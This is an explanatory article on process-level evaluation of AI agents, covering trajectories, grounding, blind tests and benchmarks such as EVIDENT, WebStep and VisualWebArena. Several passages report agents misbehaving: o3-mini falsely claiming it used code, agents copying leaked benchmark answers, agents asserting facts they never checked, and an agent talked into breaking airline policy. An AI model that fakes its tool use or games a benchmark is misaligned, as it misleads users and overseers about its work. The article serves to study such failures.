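# Process-level evaluation of AI agents: measuring how an agent reaches its actions as well as whether they are correct

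## Agents, observations and success scores: the background

Process-level evaluation of AI agents scores how an agent arrives at an action or an answer, as well as whether the result is correct. An agent here is an AI model that repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action until the task ends. Such agents operate web browsers, desktop software and robots. Most published scores for them depend only on how an attempt ended, so an agent that had to book a particular room passes if the booking exists. Process measures use the record of the whole attempt. Researchers developed them partly because an agent can reach the correct result without looking at the evidence it should have based its decision on.

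### The agent loop

In a hypothetical task, a traveller asks an agent to book a hotel room with a sea view. The booking site lists three rooms with uninformative names at the same price, and only the photographs show the view from each.

Microsoft's documentation for computer-use models describes a loop. A developer's application sends the model a request, optionally with a screenshot of the starting page. The model replies with an action, such as a click at given coordinates or a request for a new screenshot. The application carries out the action, captures the new state of the screen and sends it back. This repeats until the model stops returning actions or the developer ends the loop. The software that carries out these steps is called the harness, and the model can access the page only through it. Evaluating "an agent" therefore means evaluating the harness and the model together, according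 to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

Many agents also write out reasoning between observation and action. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for this. At step $t$, the agent chooses its next action based on its context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which is everything it has observed and done so far. *ReAct* adds another kind of action, which is to write a piece of text called a thought. A thought doesn't affect the environment or return an observation. It is only added to the context, so that $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \text{thought})$. If the hotel agent writes "Room 2 looks onto the sea", that sentence is in the context for every later step, even if the model never received a photograph of Room 2. An evaluator therefore has to check what an agent wrote about an observation against what the agent received.

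### What a trajectory records

A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations, stated reasoning and actions in one attempt. Some developers call it a transcript or trace. The record is simple for an agent that works only with text and tools. Anthropic, for example, uses the full list of messages at the end of the run, including every tool call and result.

For agents that work on a screen, the record also needs screenshots. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks on live websites, logs each attempt as a sequence of screenshots, actions and intermediate observations, up to 50 steps. It scores attempts from the saved screenshots alone, without revisiting the site, because prices and pages change and the score has to reflect what the agent was shown at the time.

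A robot's record contains more data. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests physical exploration in simulated kitchens. At each decision, the model receives three camera images (two of the scene, one from the wrist), readings of the robot's position and posture, the elapsed time and the number of decisions left. It replies with one of four commands: move the arm, drive the base, wait, or give up. An episode can last up to 200 decisions. Datasets of robot demonstrations often include motor-control data. For every timestep, *RADAR* (2026) stores three image streams, eight numbers for the robot's state, eight for its action, and a timestamp. None of these fields contains stated reasoning, so a team that wants to compare an agent's stated reasoning with its movements has to save the reasoning separately.

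The *RoboQuest* harness keeps the whole conversation, including the model's earlier reasoning, but drops all images except those from the two most recent observations. Suppose the robot reads a label under a mug and chooses a mug thirty decisions later. A complete log still contains the picture of the label, but when the model chooses, it has only whatever it wrote down about the label. An evaluation should therefore specify whether it scores that the evidence is in the trajectory or that the evidence was available when the agent acted.

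### One fact, several channels

A visual agent can receive the same fact in more than one way. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 910 tasks on a copied shop, a forum and a classifieds site, described the usual ways for web pages. The harness can send the agent the page's code or its accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the kind that assistive technologies use. It can send a screenshot, either plain or with a numbered box around every clickable element. It can also run a separate captioning model on each picture and add the descriptions to the outline as text.

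Agents can also receive feedback on their actions. The agents in *Embodied Skill Bench* (2026), a robotics benchmark, receive camera images, robot state and a report of how the last command went. On the hotel site, feedback would be the page that appears after a click.

An agent could learn that a room has a sea view from the pixels in a photograph, hidden alternative text reading "sea view double", a file name in the page code, a machine-written caption, or a confirmation message saying "your sea-view room is reserved". Only the pixels require the agent to interpret an image, and the confirmation comes too late to justify the booking.

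Koh and colleagues' results show how much the choice of channel matters. They designed every task to need visual understanding, but GPT-4 still completed 7.25% of the tasks with only the accessibility tree. Adding captions raised that to 12.75%. GPT-4V, the version of the model that accepts images, reached 15.05% with the screenshot added, and 16.37% with numbered boxes in place of the plain tree. Human volunteers completed 88.7%. The larger gain came from putting the pictures into words, although the two GPT-4V figures also involve a different model. The success rate of an agent with all of these inputs doesn't show which one supplied the deciding fact. In *SCIENCEBOARD*, a benchmark of scientific software, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran text-only, screenshot-only and combined inputs as separate conditions, which at least allows their results to be compared.

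The developer chooses the channel, sometimes page by page. OpenAI's developer guide offers one toolset that works through screenshots and mouse actions and another that reads page text. A sample program built on the text version fills in a visitor-badge form without sending the model any images. Anthropic tests whether its browser agent picks the right method for each context, because reading page code is quick but uses many tokens (the units of text a model processes), while screenshots are slower but use fewer. A "visual agent" may therefore have done a task without vision, and an evaluator who has not logged the channel will not know whether it did.

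### Outcome scores and what they leave out

An outcome score looks only at the end of the attempt. In its usual form it is an average,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts and $s_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ passed and 0 if it failed. A process measure can have the same form. The difference is that its $s_i$ depends on the whole trajectory.

Final-action accuracy is the share of attempts in which the agent's final action was correct. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) applies a version of it to content moderation, with partial credit for cautious choices such as passing a case to a human. A correct verdict does not show whether the agent opened the reported post, the user's history or anything else, and when there are few possible verdicts, a guess will often be right. The benchmark therefore separately measures the share of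 required sources that the agent visited.

Answer accuracy is the share of questions that the agent answered correctly. Depending on the task, a grader may require an exact match, look for required phrases, or ask a language model whether two answers mean the same. Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) show what this score omits in *Answering Without Arriving*. Their agent had to walk through a simulated house to a target object and then answer multiple-choice questions about things along a reference route. In 200 episodes it never reached a target. It travelled about a metre on average and usually got stuck. It still answered 45.5% of 800 questions correctly, and someone who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect that the navigation had failed completely. The same model scored 45.4% without images, when given only the question, the choices and the name of the target's room. Blind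 guessing would score about 33%. When the researchers replayed the reference route and gave the model the relevant frames, accuracy rose to 57.4%. They tested one small model with a harness that ended episodes quickly, so other setups would probably produce different numbers.

Task success rate is the share of attempts that leave the world in the required state. This is stricter than taking the agent's word. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. *RoboQuest* fixes the score when the robot presses a submit button, and the episode succeeds only if every goal condition holds at that moment. The score does not depend on how the robot came to press the button. The best of five leading models succeeded in 23% of episodes, and Liu and colleagues had to go through the episodes in full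 to find out why agents failed. They found that agents often committed themselves before observing what the task required.

Success rates also don't distinguish between kinds of failure. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, compared three small web agents with success rates between 34% and 37%. UI-TARS found the correct item in 49.2% of tasks and finished the job in 73.9% of those. GUI-Owl found it less often (43.3%) but finished more reliably (78.6%), so a developer would want to fix different things in each.

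### Grounding

None of these scores measures grounding, which is whether an action or answer depends on evidence the agent observed in this attempt. Nam and colleagues describe an agent that had to find out what the health site WebMD says about burnout. It answered confidently that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition tied to stress. The page it had reached was a list of search results with titles such as "Diabetes Burnout" and "Parental Burnout", and the statement appeared nowhere on it. The model had supplied the answer from its training. The trajectory doesn't show whether the statement is true, but either way it is ungrounded because nothing the agent observed supports it.

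Much of the literature on screen agents uses "grounding" in a narrower sense. In tests such as ScreenSpot, "GUI grounding" means finding an element on the screen from a description, for instance the coordinates of the button marked "Book". An agent can find the button perfectly and still book a room it knows nothing about. *VisualWebArena* uses "visually grounded" for tasks meant to require vision, which leaves open how any particular agent solved them.

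### Three questions about a hotel booking

Suppose Room 2 is the one facing the sea, and the outcome score checks the hotel's database for a booking of it. Four agents attempt the task.

Four agents book Room 2 in different ways, and each scores 1. Agent A opens the three photographs and writes that Room 2 looks onto the sea before booking it. Agent B books without opening a photograph, perhaps because Room 2 was first in the list. Agent C books first, then opens the room's photograph and reports a sea view. Agent D opens all three photographs and writes that Room 3 has the view, but still books Room 2.

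B fails on evidence seeking because the agent never opened the photo. An attempt like this, which passes the outcome score although the agent never observed the required evidence, is called an ungrounded success. C had not opened the photo when it booked, so its booking was a premature action that was correct only by luck. D lacks reasoning-action consistency because its booking does not match what the agent said it saw. A passes every check, but agreement between its stated reasoning and its booking is weaker than faithfulness, which would require that the reasoning reflect what actually caused the booking.

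Such checks can be very small. One sample in OpenAI's guide asks a model to report a parcel's locker number, which is inside a folded panel on the page. The script reports success only if the panel is open at the end. This rules out runs in which the model never uncovered the number, but it doesn't establish that the model took another screenshot after the panel opened.

### From end states to trajectories

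Researchers have occasionally checked how agents reach their answers since the modern agent loop was introduced. In 2022, Yao and colleagues read 50 of their agent's correctly answered attempts and judged that three (6%) relied on invented reasoning or facts. They also read 50 correct answers from the same model reasoning without actions, and judged that 14% had this problem. These checks supplemented their main result, which was accuracy.

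The benchmarks that followed mostly scored the end state. *VisualWebArena* gave a score of 1 or 0 at the final step, and Chung and colleagues list WebArena, WebVoyager and several others that also had no process evaluation. Researchers who did compare whole sequences often matched them step by step against a reference solution. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) notes that this method counts any action missing from the reference as a failure, even though agents often need exploratory steps. An agent that opened the photograph of Room 3 to rule it out could therefore fail.

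Trajectory scoring spread during 2025. *Agent-X* (Ashraf, Saqib and colleagues, 2025) scored individual reasoning steps and tool calls on 828 tasks with images and video. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) used a language model to assess tool-using agents that final-answer accuracy would have rated as equal. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) provided human labels for the effectiveness of each step. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then collected over 67,000 human annotations on more than 2,800 subgoals of desktop tasks. By November, *ROAM-Bench* (2026) was checking a robot's outcomes separately from the observations its task required.

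Rising success rates were probably a major reason for the interest in process-level evaluation. In 2024 the best agent on *VisualWebArena* completed about one task in six. In 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4%, or about five in six, on OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is rough, but when agents pass this often, it becomes worth examining how they pass. Wang and colleagues add that stronger agents are also better at reaching the correct end state by undesirable means.

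Much of this work awards credit for progress or asks a judge whether the path looks sensible, rather than measuring grounding. An agent can follow a sensible path and still end with a claim it never verified. Not everyone agrees that the path should count. Anthropic warns that checking for specific steps in a fixed order makes tests brittle, because agents find valid routes that the designers did not anticipate, and concludes that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". This is a sound objection to step matching, but it applies less to *EVIDENT*, which specifies the information the agent must observe and lets it take any route. For a question about a protection plan, for example, the agent must have seen the plan's name, price, accident coverage and warranty terms, but it can find them on any page.

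## How a correct final action can hide weak grounding

In the hotel example, Agent A looked at the photographs before booking the sea-view room and Agent B didn't, yet both scored 1. Over many attempts, an agent that usually acts like B can have the same success rate as one that usually acts like A.

### A score as a mixture

Suppose an agent bases its action on the required evidence in a share $g$ of its attempts, and a fraction $a$ of those actions are correct. In the remaining attempts it takes a shortcut, which leads to the correct action a fraction $b$ of the time. Its score is then

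$$S = ga + (1-g)b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = \frac{S-b}{a-b}.$$

The score alone doesn't determine $g$. Two hypothetical agents in a five-room version of the hotel task are both right 95% of the time when they look at the photographs. The careful agent usually looks, and otherwise picks a room at random, which is right 20% of the time. The shortcut agent usually books whichever room is listed first, which on this site happens to be the right one 75% of the time.

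| | Careful agent | Shortcut agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score, $S$ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy of the shortcut, $b$ | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Share of attempts that use the evidence, $g$ | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Share of successes that used the evidence, $ga/S$ | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Score after the site shuffles its list | 0.80 | 0.39 |

The difference starts to matter in the last row, where the site shuffles its rooms. Booking the top one then works only 20% of the time, so the shortcut agent's score drops to $0.25 \times 0.95 + 0.75 \times 0.20 \approx 0.39$, while the careful agent's score stays the same.

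The model is crude because real agents mix evidence and shortcuts within a single attempt. An agent that noticed the shuffled list might also start opening photographs and so lose less.

Deciding what counts as using the evidence is also hard. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules, including the correct one, and then guessed without consulting the list. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) describes agents that got faulty systems working again without identifying the fault. In most sessions, the evidence that would have distinguished the possible causes appeared. The agents could pick it out of the full record once the researchers told them what evidence to expect from each cause, but they couldn't work that out themselves. An evaluator who counted evidence as used whenever it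 appeared in the trajectory would overestimate $g$ in both cases.

*ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) notes that a correct answer "carries no trace of how it was reached". Its benchmark, in which models investigate a simulated world, therefore includes separate tests of how far a model gets using each possible shortcut, which may be prior knowledge, names and text in the interface, the format of the answer, or a scripted strategy. Blind tests similarly check how far a model gets without the image, and counterfactual tests change the scene so that a shortcut leads to the wrong action.

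### How agents get it right without the evidence

Much of the evidence of shortcuts comes from one large study of agents that mostly work with text and code. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks. They used a language model to search the logs from four of the benchmarks for shortcuts and other behaviours that accuracy doesn't measure.

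Sometimes an agent answers from memory, correctly or not, instead of checking a source. One agent couldn't get into a review website it needed and returned a value from "external knowledge". In tests by Nam and colleagues, an agent recommended a data analytics course as beginner-friendly without opening the course's page. *SearchAtlas* (2026), an analysis of search agents, also found a small group of correct answers that came from prior knowledge and had no support in the retrieved pages. Memory is more reliable for facts that rarely change, such as a country's capital, than for facts that change often, such as a hotel's prices.

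An agent can also learn what an image shows from text. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, saw agents take an answer from a caption without analysing the image or video. On CORE-Bench, an agent has to rerun the code behind a published study and report the results. The model o4-mini searched the plotting code for an axis label instead of producing the figure and reading the label there. That gives the right answer as long as the code and the figure agree.

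Habits tied to the wording of a task are harder to spot because the agent may write nothing about them. For example, an agent might book the top room whenever a request mentions a view. Kapoor and colleagues report that some agents raised their accuracy on AssistantBench, a set of errands on the live web, by guessing from common patterns when they should have searched.

A guess is more likely to be right when there are few options. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) notes that a random guess is right half the time on FEVER, a fact-checking task, so an agent gains more there by giving up on a fruitless search and answering from memory. On CORE-Bench, o4-mini failed to run a simulation that compared schedulers (programs that allocate computing jobs). It narrowed the question to two schedulers and relied on how such programs typically behave to name one as the heaviest energy user and the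 other as the fastest.

Finally, the agent may find the benchmark's own answers. Kapoor and colleagues count eight cases on AssistantBench in which agents came across an official answer in a public dataset or a research paper. The logs printed in an earlier version, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), are good evidence that agents run into leaked answers, but weaker evidence that they copy them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked which eatery open at 11 pm was closest to a park, found "McDonald's" in the dataset, then searched for the restaurant's opening hours to confirm it. GPT-4.1 came across an answer but submitted a blank.

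*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists clearer cases, in which coding agents looked up later versions of the code in its change history and cybersecurity agents found solutions on blogs. The problem can also come from the harness. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 testing an agent on TAU-bench, a benchmark of airline customer service, but threw out the results after they found in the logs that the official agent's prompt contained real test examples.

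Nam and colleagues directly measured how common ungrounded success is on live websites, where it made up 34.5% of all attempts by their strongest agent, Gemini. For AssistantBench there is only an indirect measure. The language model flagged an instruction violation in 44.7% of successful attempts and 67.0% of failed ones. In the example given, an agent found the nearest bar and asserted that it had wheelchair access without checking any source. People who reviewed 49 attempts flagged under this rubric agreed with 87% of the flags. But the rubric is loosely worded and may have caught other kinds of violation, and nobody measured how many it missed. The 44.7% figure suggests that unsupported claims were common among the successes of these 2025 models, but I wouldn't treat it as a precise estimate.

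### Equal scores, different processes

The mixture shows that equal scores could hide different processes, and Chung and colleagues built the WebStep benchmark to measure whether they do. It has ten websites, each driven by a structured model of the site's contents. The agent sees only ordinary web pages, while the software behind them records which items the agent opened, what information each page revealed and which actions it completed. Each of the 1,800 tasks has exactly one correct item. Many also have decoys that look identical to it in the search results and differ only in details shown on their own pages, such as the seller or delivery policy. The decoys keep $b$ low, because an agent that picks from the search results alone will often pick one.

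An attempt passes on exploration if the correct item is the last one the agent opened before it first attempted the final action. Execution is the success rate among attempts that passed on exploration. UI-TARS and GUI-Owl, whose results appeared above, differ on both measures. The third small agent, Fara, succeeded about as often as they did (35.7%) but explored far less. It took 18.9 steps per task, against 28.3 for GUI-Owl and 35.0 for UI-TARS, and saw the smallest share of the relevant information. It also tended to take the final action earlier than OpenAI's agent, one of the stronger agents compared. An earlier preprint by Chung and colleagues reported success rates of 31–33% for the three small agents, compared with 34–37% in the current version. In both versions, UI-TARS is the best of the three at exploration and the worst at execution.

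The stronger agents also differ. Claude's agent succeeded in 85.3% of tasks and OpenAI's in 82.7%. On the question-and-answer site, Claude's agent was 30 percentage points more likely than OpenAI's to navigate between pages when the task called for it, but 6.7 points less likely to open an item to inspect it.

Multiplying exploration by execution gives 35.5% for Fara, 34.0% for GUI-Owl and 36.4% for UI-TARS, all within a point of their actual success rates. So these agents almost never succeeded without having just opened the right item's page. WebStep is good evidence that the same score can come from different strengths and weaknesses, but not that the successes were ungrounded, probably in large part because of its decoys.

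*Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper split between output and process when comparing people with agents. The study gave 30 short psychological tasks to 97 people and to agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made 50 runs each. The agents worked from screenshots of the same pages. On 13 of the tasks, there was no statistically significant difference between the agents' scores and the people's.

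They then trained a classifier to tell people from agents on each task. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen agent as more agent-like than a randomly chosen person (0.5 is guessing). On the 13 matched tasks, the classifier's AUC averaged 0.55 when it used scores and 0.88 when it used features of the process, such as the order of clicks or how a player reacted to a loss. In a picture-selection CAPTCHA, people and agents did equally well but clicked through the tiles in different patterns.

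This comparison slightly favours the process features, since the classifier had several of them and only one score. More importantly, it measures whether agents behave like people rather than whether their actions are grounded. An agent can click tiles in an inhuman order and still look carefully at every picture. When the researchers trained models directly on a task's process features, the models moved much closer to human behaviour on that task, but most of the advantage over simply imitating people's choices disappeared on other tasks. A developer could probably use the same kind of training to make an agent look diligent.

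### The case for scoring the process

In a position paper in the Findings of EACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, Gritta and colleagues argue that accuracy is not enough for agents in fields such as medicine, finance and law. Their reason is that an agent can get the right answer after skipping a step, relying on outdated memory or pretending to use a tool. People will then trust it more than they should, and may carry its unverified claims into later work. When something goes wrong, nobody can trace the failure to its source.

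Their remedy is a checklist for each task, written by people who know the field. A language model reads the entire trajectory and answers yes or no to every question on the list. The compliance score is

$$C = \frac{\sum_j w_j y_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and $w_j$ is the importance of question $j$. In the unweighted version every $w_j$ is 1.

In one of their tasks, the agent has to add up the points scored by all drivers older than 28 in the Formula 1 race after the one in which Kimi Räikkönen told his team to leave him alone. The answer is 46, and the checklist has twelve questions. GPT-4.1 got the answer right with a compliance score of 84, losing marks only because it did the final addition itself when the checklist required a code tool. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but picked the wrong drivers and got the answer wrong. o3-mini scored 25 because it never checked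 the race calendar, made up the next race and falsely reported using code to add the points.

The full study covers 15 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and five new questions that couldn't have leaked. On GAIA, o3-mini answered 40.0% correctly and GPT-4.1-mini 33.3%, but their weighted compliance scores were 44.3 and 70.2, respectively. Someone choosing by accuracy would pick o3-mini, which tended to fake its tool use.

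That reversal is striking, but the accuracy gap is six correct answers against five. Nine of the twelve Formula 1 questions on the checklist also ask whether the agent used a suitable kind of tool, and only three ask whether it identified the right race or drivers. GPT-4.1 lost 16 points for adding five numbers without a tool, although it had found all the evidence it needed. Compliance is therefore closer to following a protocol than to grounding. A bigger weakness is that the study never changes the conditions to see whether the low-compliance agents fail more often. If the mixture is right, they should do so when their shortcuts stop working, but 20 questions under fixed conditions can't show it.

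### When a correct result is enough

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave later, and that a success that depends on a quirk of the test may not survive a small change. They are answering the objection that users want the right result and don't care how the agent got it, which they call the "a win is a win" principle. They say this objection confuses evaluation with deployment.

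I think the objection holds in more cases than this reply implies. If the hotel site never shuffles its list, the shortcut agent will keep booking the right room 80% of the time, just as the careful agent does. Inspecting the shortcut agent's trajectories would help little, because learning that a particular booking was ungrounded lowers the chance that it is right only from 80% to 75%. For the careful agent, the chance falls to 20%, so inspection is well worth doing. Process also matters less when the user can easily check the result and undo a mistake.

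Evaluators can be wrong about the right path, too. In an example from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking test. It failed the test as written but found a better solution for the customer. Like Anthropic, Google expresses reservations about enforcing a fixed sequence of steps in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*. For complex tasks, it still recommends a check that covers whether the agent's steps were safe.

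Reading the logs can also show that an agent scored poorly because of faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed TAU-bench's 50 airline tasks and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of them. With those tasks removed, the average share of tasks that a model completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The objection fails when conditions are likely to change. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on this five-out-of-five measure, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to let a pushy customer talk it into breaking the airline's policy. An airline that expects pushy customers needs to know about that difference. The objection also fails when the user cares about the process itself. Someone who asks an agent to reproduce a study wants to know whether the code produces the published result, and the agent can't establish that by guessing the result correctly.

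### When a shortcut is legitimate

Some shortcuts are good engineering. Anthropic notes that an agent summarising a Wikipedia article does better to extract the text from the page code, while one shopping for a laptop case on Amazon does better with screenshots, because the code of a shop page is so long. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) presents a tool that lets desktop agents read an application's accessibility data before they fall back on the image. With it, the success rate of OpenAI's Codex agent rose from 41.1% to 50.0%. The tool also changed how the agent clicks and checks its actions, so the gain can't all be attributed to reading text. Still, an evaluator who marked the agent down for not looking at the pixels would be penalising an improvement.

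This objection is right about grounding in general. An agent that reads "sea view" in the page code has observed evidence during this attempt, and its booking depends on that evidence. Its success is therefore grounded, even though it took a non-visual shortcut.

Whether the shortcut should count against the agent depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. If the claim is that the agent can judge a view from a photograph, a run in which it read the answer in the page code is no evidence for it, and the evaluator has to remove the text. If the claim is only that the agent books the right room based on something it observed, the text is fine as long as it is accurate and will be there in real use, neither of which is guaranteed. TACTILE warns that accessibility data is often incomplete, out of date or misleading. If a new building goes up across the road, for example, a hotel might replace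 the photograph but not the description, and an agent that reads only the description would then book a room facing the building.

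## Testing for non-visual shortcuts by removing or changing the input

A blind test removes the visual input and runs the same tasks again. For example, an evaluator who suspects that an agent books hotel rooms without using the photographs can blank them out. If the agent still books the room with a sea view most of the time, it has another way to find the answer. A counterfactual test keeps the photographs but changes what they show, for example by swapping the pictures of Rooms 2 and 3, so that the correct booking changes too. Both tests compare scores, so nobody has to read a trajectory.

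### How to run a blind test

The evaluator runs the agent normally, then reruns it on the same tasks without the image, keeping everything else fixed. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), a benchmark of planning questions about videos, kept the same questions, permitted answers, text-generation settings and scoring.

The model also has to stay the same when the input changes. *SAW-Bench* (2026) has a baseline called "Blind LLM", a language-only model that never receives images or video. This is a good test of how well a model can do from the wording of the questions alone, but it doesn't show what the tested agent does without its images. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* points out that the text model Qwen3-8B is not the visual model Qwen3-VL-8B with its images removed.

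Tests that remove an image usually have to put something in its place. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026), an audit of image benchmarks, used a black picture because some models don't accept a request without an image. *VibePrevisBench* (2026), which tests coding agents that build animated 3D scenes, used a text placeholder. Models react differently to missing images. When Lan and colleagues asked for descriptions of a black picture, 99.9% of Gemma-3's descriptions contained an object that wasn't there, while InternVL3 scored zero on every measure, presumably because it named no objects.

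The evaluator also has to decide whether to remove text derived from the image. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* removed such text along with the videos, so its test measures dependence on visual information in general, not just on pixels. An agent that receives captions is worth testing both with only the pixels removed and with the captions removed too. If its score stays about the same in the first test but drops sharply in the second, the agent was relying on the captions.

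The evaluator then needs to compare the blind score with the full score and with chance. Chance is 25% on questions with four options, but it has no obvious value on a website, so the evaluator has to measure it by running a script that acts at random. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten psychology experiments that agents complete in a browser. The script averaged 31 points out of 100, because finishing the experiment earns points and a script that keeps pressing keys always finishes.

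Suppose that on an invented four-option benchmark an agent scores 80% with images and 60% without. The share of its above-chance score that depends on the image is

$$\frac{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{blind}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{80 - 60}{80 - 25} = \frac{20}{55} \approx 0.36.$$

The agent scores 55 points above chance with the image and 35 points above chance without it, so the image accounts for the remaining 20 points. The 60% accuracy without the image is also an estimate of $b$, the accuracy of the shortcut in the mixture above, provided the agent would take the same shortcut with the image available.

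Small samples make this comparison unreliable. If the two runs are independent, the 20-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points on 100 tasks and about 13 points on 25. *VibePrevisBench* removed the images on only eight tasks, and the overall score of its DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agent fell by an average of 0.8 points, with a standard deviation of 6. The agent may have gained nothing from the images it received while working, but eight tasks are too few to rule out a benefit of a few points. The benchmark also sensibly included a rerun with nothing changed, which shows how much scores vary between identical runs.

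### Text that gives the picture away

When an agent scores high without seeing the images, the information it needs is often also available as text. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, built an online survey to test whether agents could pass the checks researchers use to screen out bots and careless respondents. One page had four questions that each required choosing between two pictures. Three small language models that couldn't process images took the survey 200 times each. They worked from the page's code, where the pictures' labels, alternative text and file names described what was in them. The models chose the right pictures with consistently high accuracy and passed the attention checks every time.

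Panda and colleagues then replaced those descriptions with generic tokens and left the rest of the survey unchanged. The agents still finished it, but their accuracy on the pictures fell towards the 50% expected from guessing. The first experiment showed only that the agents could do without the images, while this one identified the descriptions as the shortcut.

Of the three models tested with screenshots, only Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed the survey. When the descriptions became generic, its accuracy on the pictures fell much less than that of the text-only models. It still fell, so even this model had probably been getting some of its answers from the text.

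An evaluator who wants to test vision can withhold the text from the start. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a harness that sends the model only the instruction and a screenshot. It withholds the page code, the accessibility tree, the list of elements, the last action, any error message and the page's address. Even the address can give the model clues. In one of the study's examples of text-based input, the address of a shop page ends in "sort=price-asc", which reveals that the cheapest item comes first.

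Tang, Shang and colleagues (2026) observe in *DMV-Bench* that an agent can solve seemingly visual tasks on VisualWebArena by reading captions or alt text. Koh and colleagues' results with captions support this observation.

Tang and colleagues' own benchmark tests whether a shopping agent remembers what it saw. Each of 1,000 furniture products has a small coloured object, such as a red baseball cap, edited into its photograph, and the agent later has to use that detail to find the product again. To keep the detail out of the text, they graded descriptions on a five-level scale from a generic title to full marketing copy. The shop's text may give the type of product and a vague attribute, such as "material: varied", but no feature that would identify one item. They then searched all 13,140 text fields for the names of the added objects and their colours, and found none.

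Anyone who controls the site can easily do a search like this, and it can catch a leak before the agent runs. It would miss a paraphrase, so a blind test is still worthwhile.

### What a low blind score means

Some benchmarks clearly pass the blind test. On the six multiple-choice tasks in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, five models without visual input averaged between 22% and 26%, about what guessing would score. The benchmark's other tasks have no comparable chance level, and some questions give useful information about the goal even without the video.

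Designers can help keep the blind score low by leaving the deciding fact out of the instruction. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this in some of the 870 household tasks of SCOPER-bench. In one example, the agent has to inspect a room, clean the dishes that need cleaning and put them away. The instruction doesn't identify the dirty dish, and the designers put it where the agent has to explore to find it. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 50.5% of tasks in one of the benchmark's two simulators and 35.1% in the other. If completion fell close to zero with black images, that would mean the tasks can hardly ever be done from the text alone.

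However, a large drop doesn't show what the agent was using the image for. Fernandez and colleagues removed the screenshots from four of their experiments and left the page text in place. Two experiments had images as their content, and agents had to judge the direction of moving dots in one and recognise pictures seen earlier in the other. The other two, spotting phishing emails and choosing between outcomes in moral dilemmas, were entirely text. If the agents mainly used screenshots to read the content, their scores should have fallen only on the first two.

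Instead they fell on all four tasks. The drop was 53% for the dots and 43% for picture recognition, but also 49% for the phishing emails and 31% for the moral dilemmas, although the last drop was not statistically significant. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the agents used screenshots to navigate the interface.

They do treat the large drop on the dots as consistent with the agents reading the images, but other details of the experiment count against that. The dots moved for two seconds per trial, and the agent received one still screenshot per step, so the agents couldn't see the motion they were supposed to judge even when they had screenshots. On picture recognition, the best model with screenshots scored only 5.4 points above the script that pressed random keys, so it had little visual ability to lose.

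Blanking the whole screen therefore removes both the evidence and the agent's means of operating the page. The same doubt applies to household robots, because an agent that receives only black images can't check whether its last command worked. Even a blind score of zero on SCOPER-bench would only rule out success from text alone. It wouldn't show that an agent that succeeded with normal images had inspected the right dish.

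One safeguard is to include tasks that the agent could do from text alone, as Fernandez and colleagues did, and see whether scores on those tasks fall too. Another is to remove only the deciding evidence, which on the hotel site would mean blanking the three photographs and leaving the prices and buttons visible.

### Removing or replacing one object

Lan and colleagues compared the effects of removing all or part of an image on seven open models. Their main test used 300 questions from POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Six models scored 50% or 51% when the entire picture was black, and the seventh scored 57%, so by this measure POPE requires vision. But accuracy was still 85–89% with only the top half black and 76–81% with three quarters black, compared with 94–98% on intact pictures. Lan and colleagues conclude that accuracy overstates how much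 the models depend on fine visual detail.

Part of this robustness comes from the yes/no format. In a version of the test that broke down the errors, Qwen3-VL-8B with three quarters of the picture black still correctly answered "no" for 96% of the absent objects, but it recognised only 58% of the objects that were present, down from 95%. Answering "no" is reasonable when a model can't find an object, and it is the right answer to about half of POPE's questions. Average accuracy therefore understates how much the models depend on the picture, and an evaluator should report results for present and absent objects separately.

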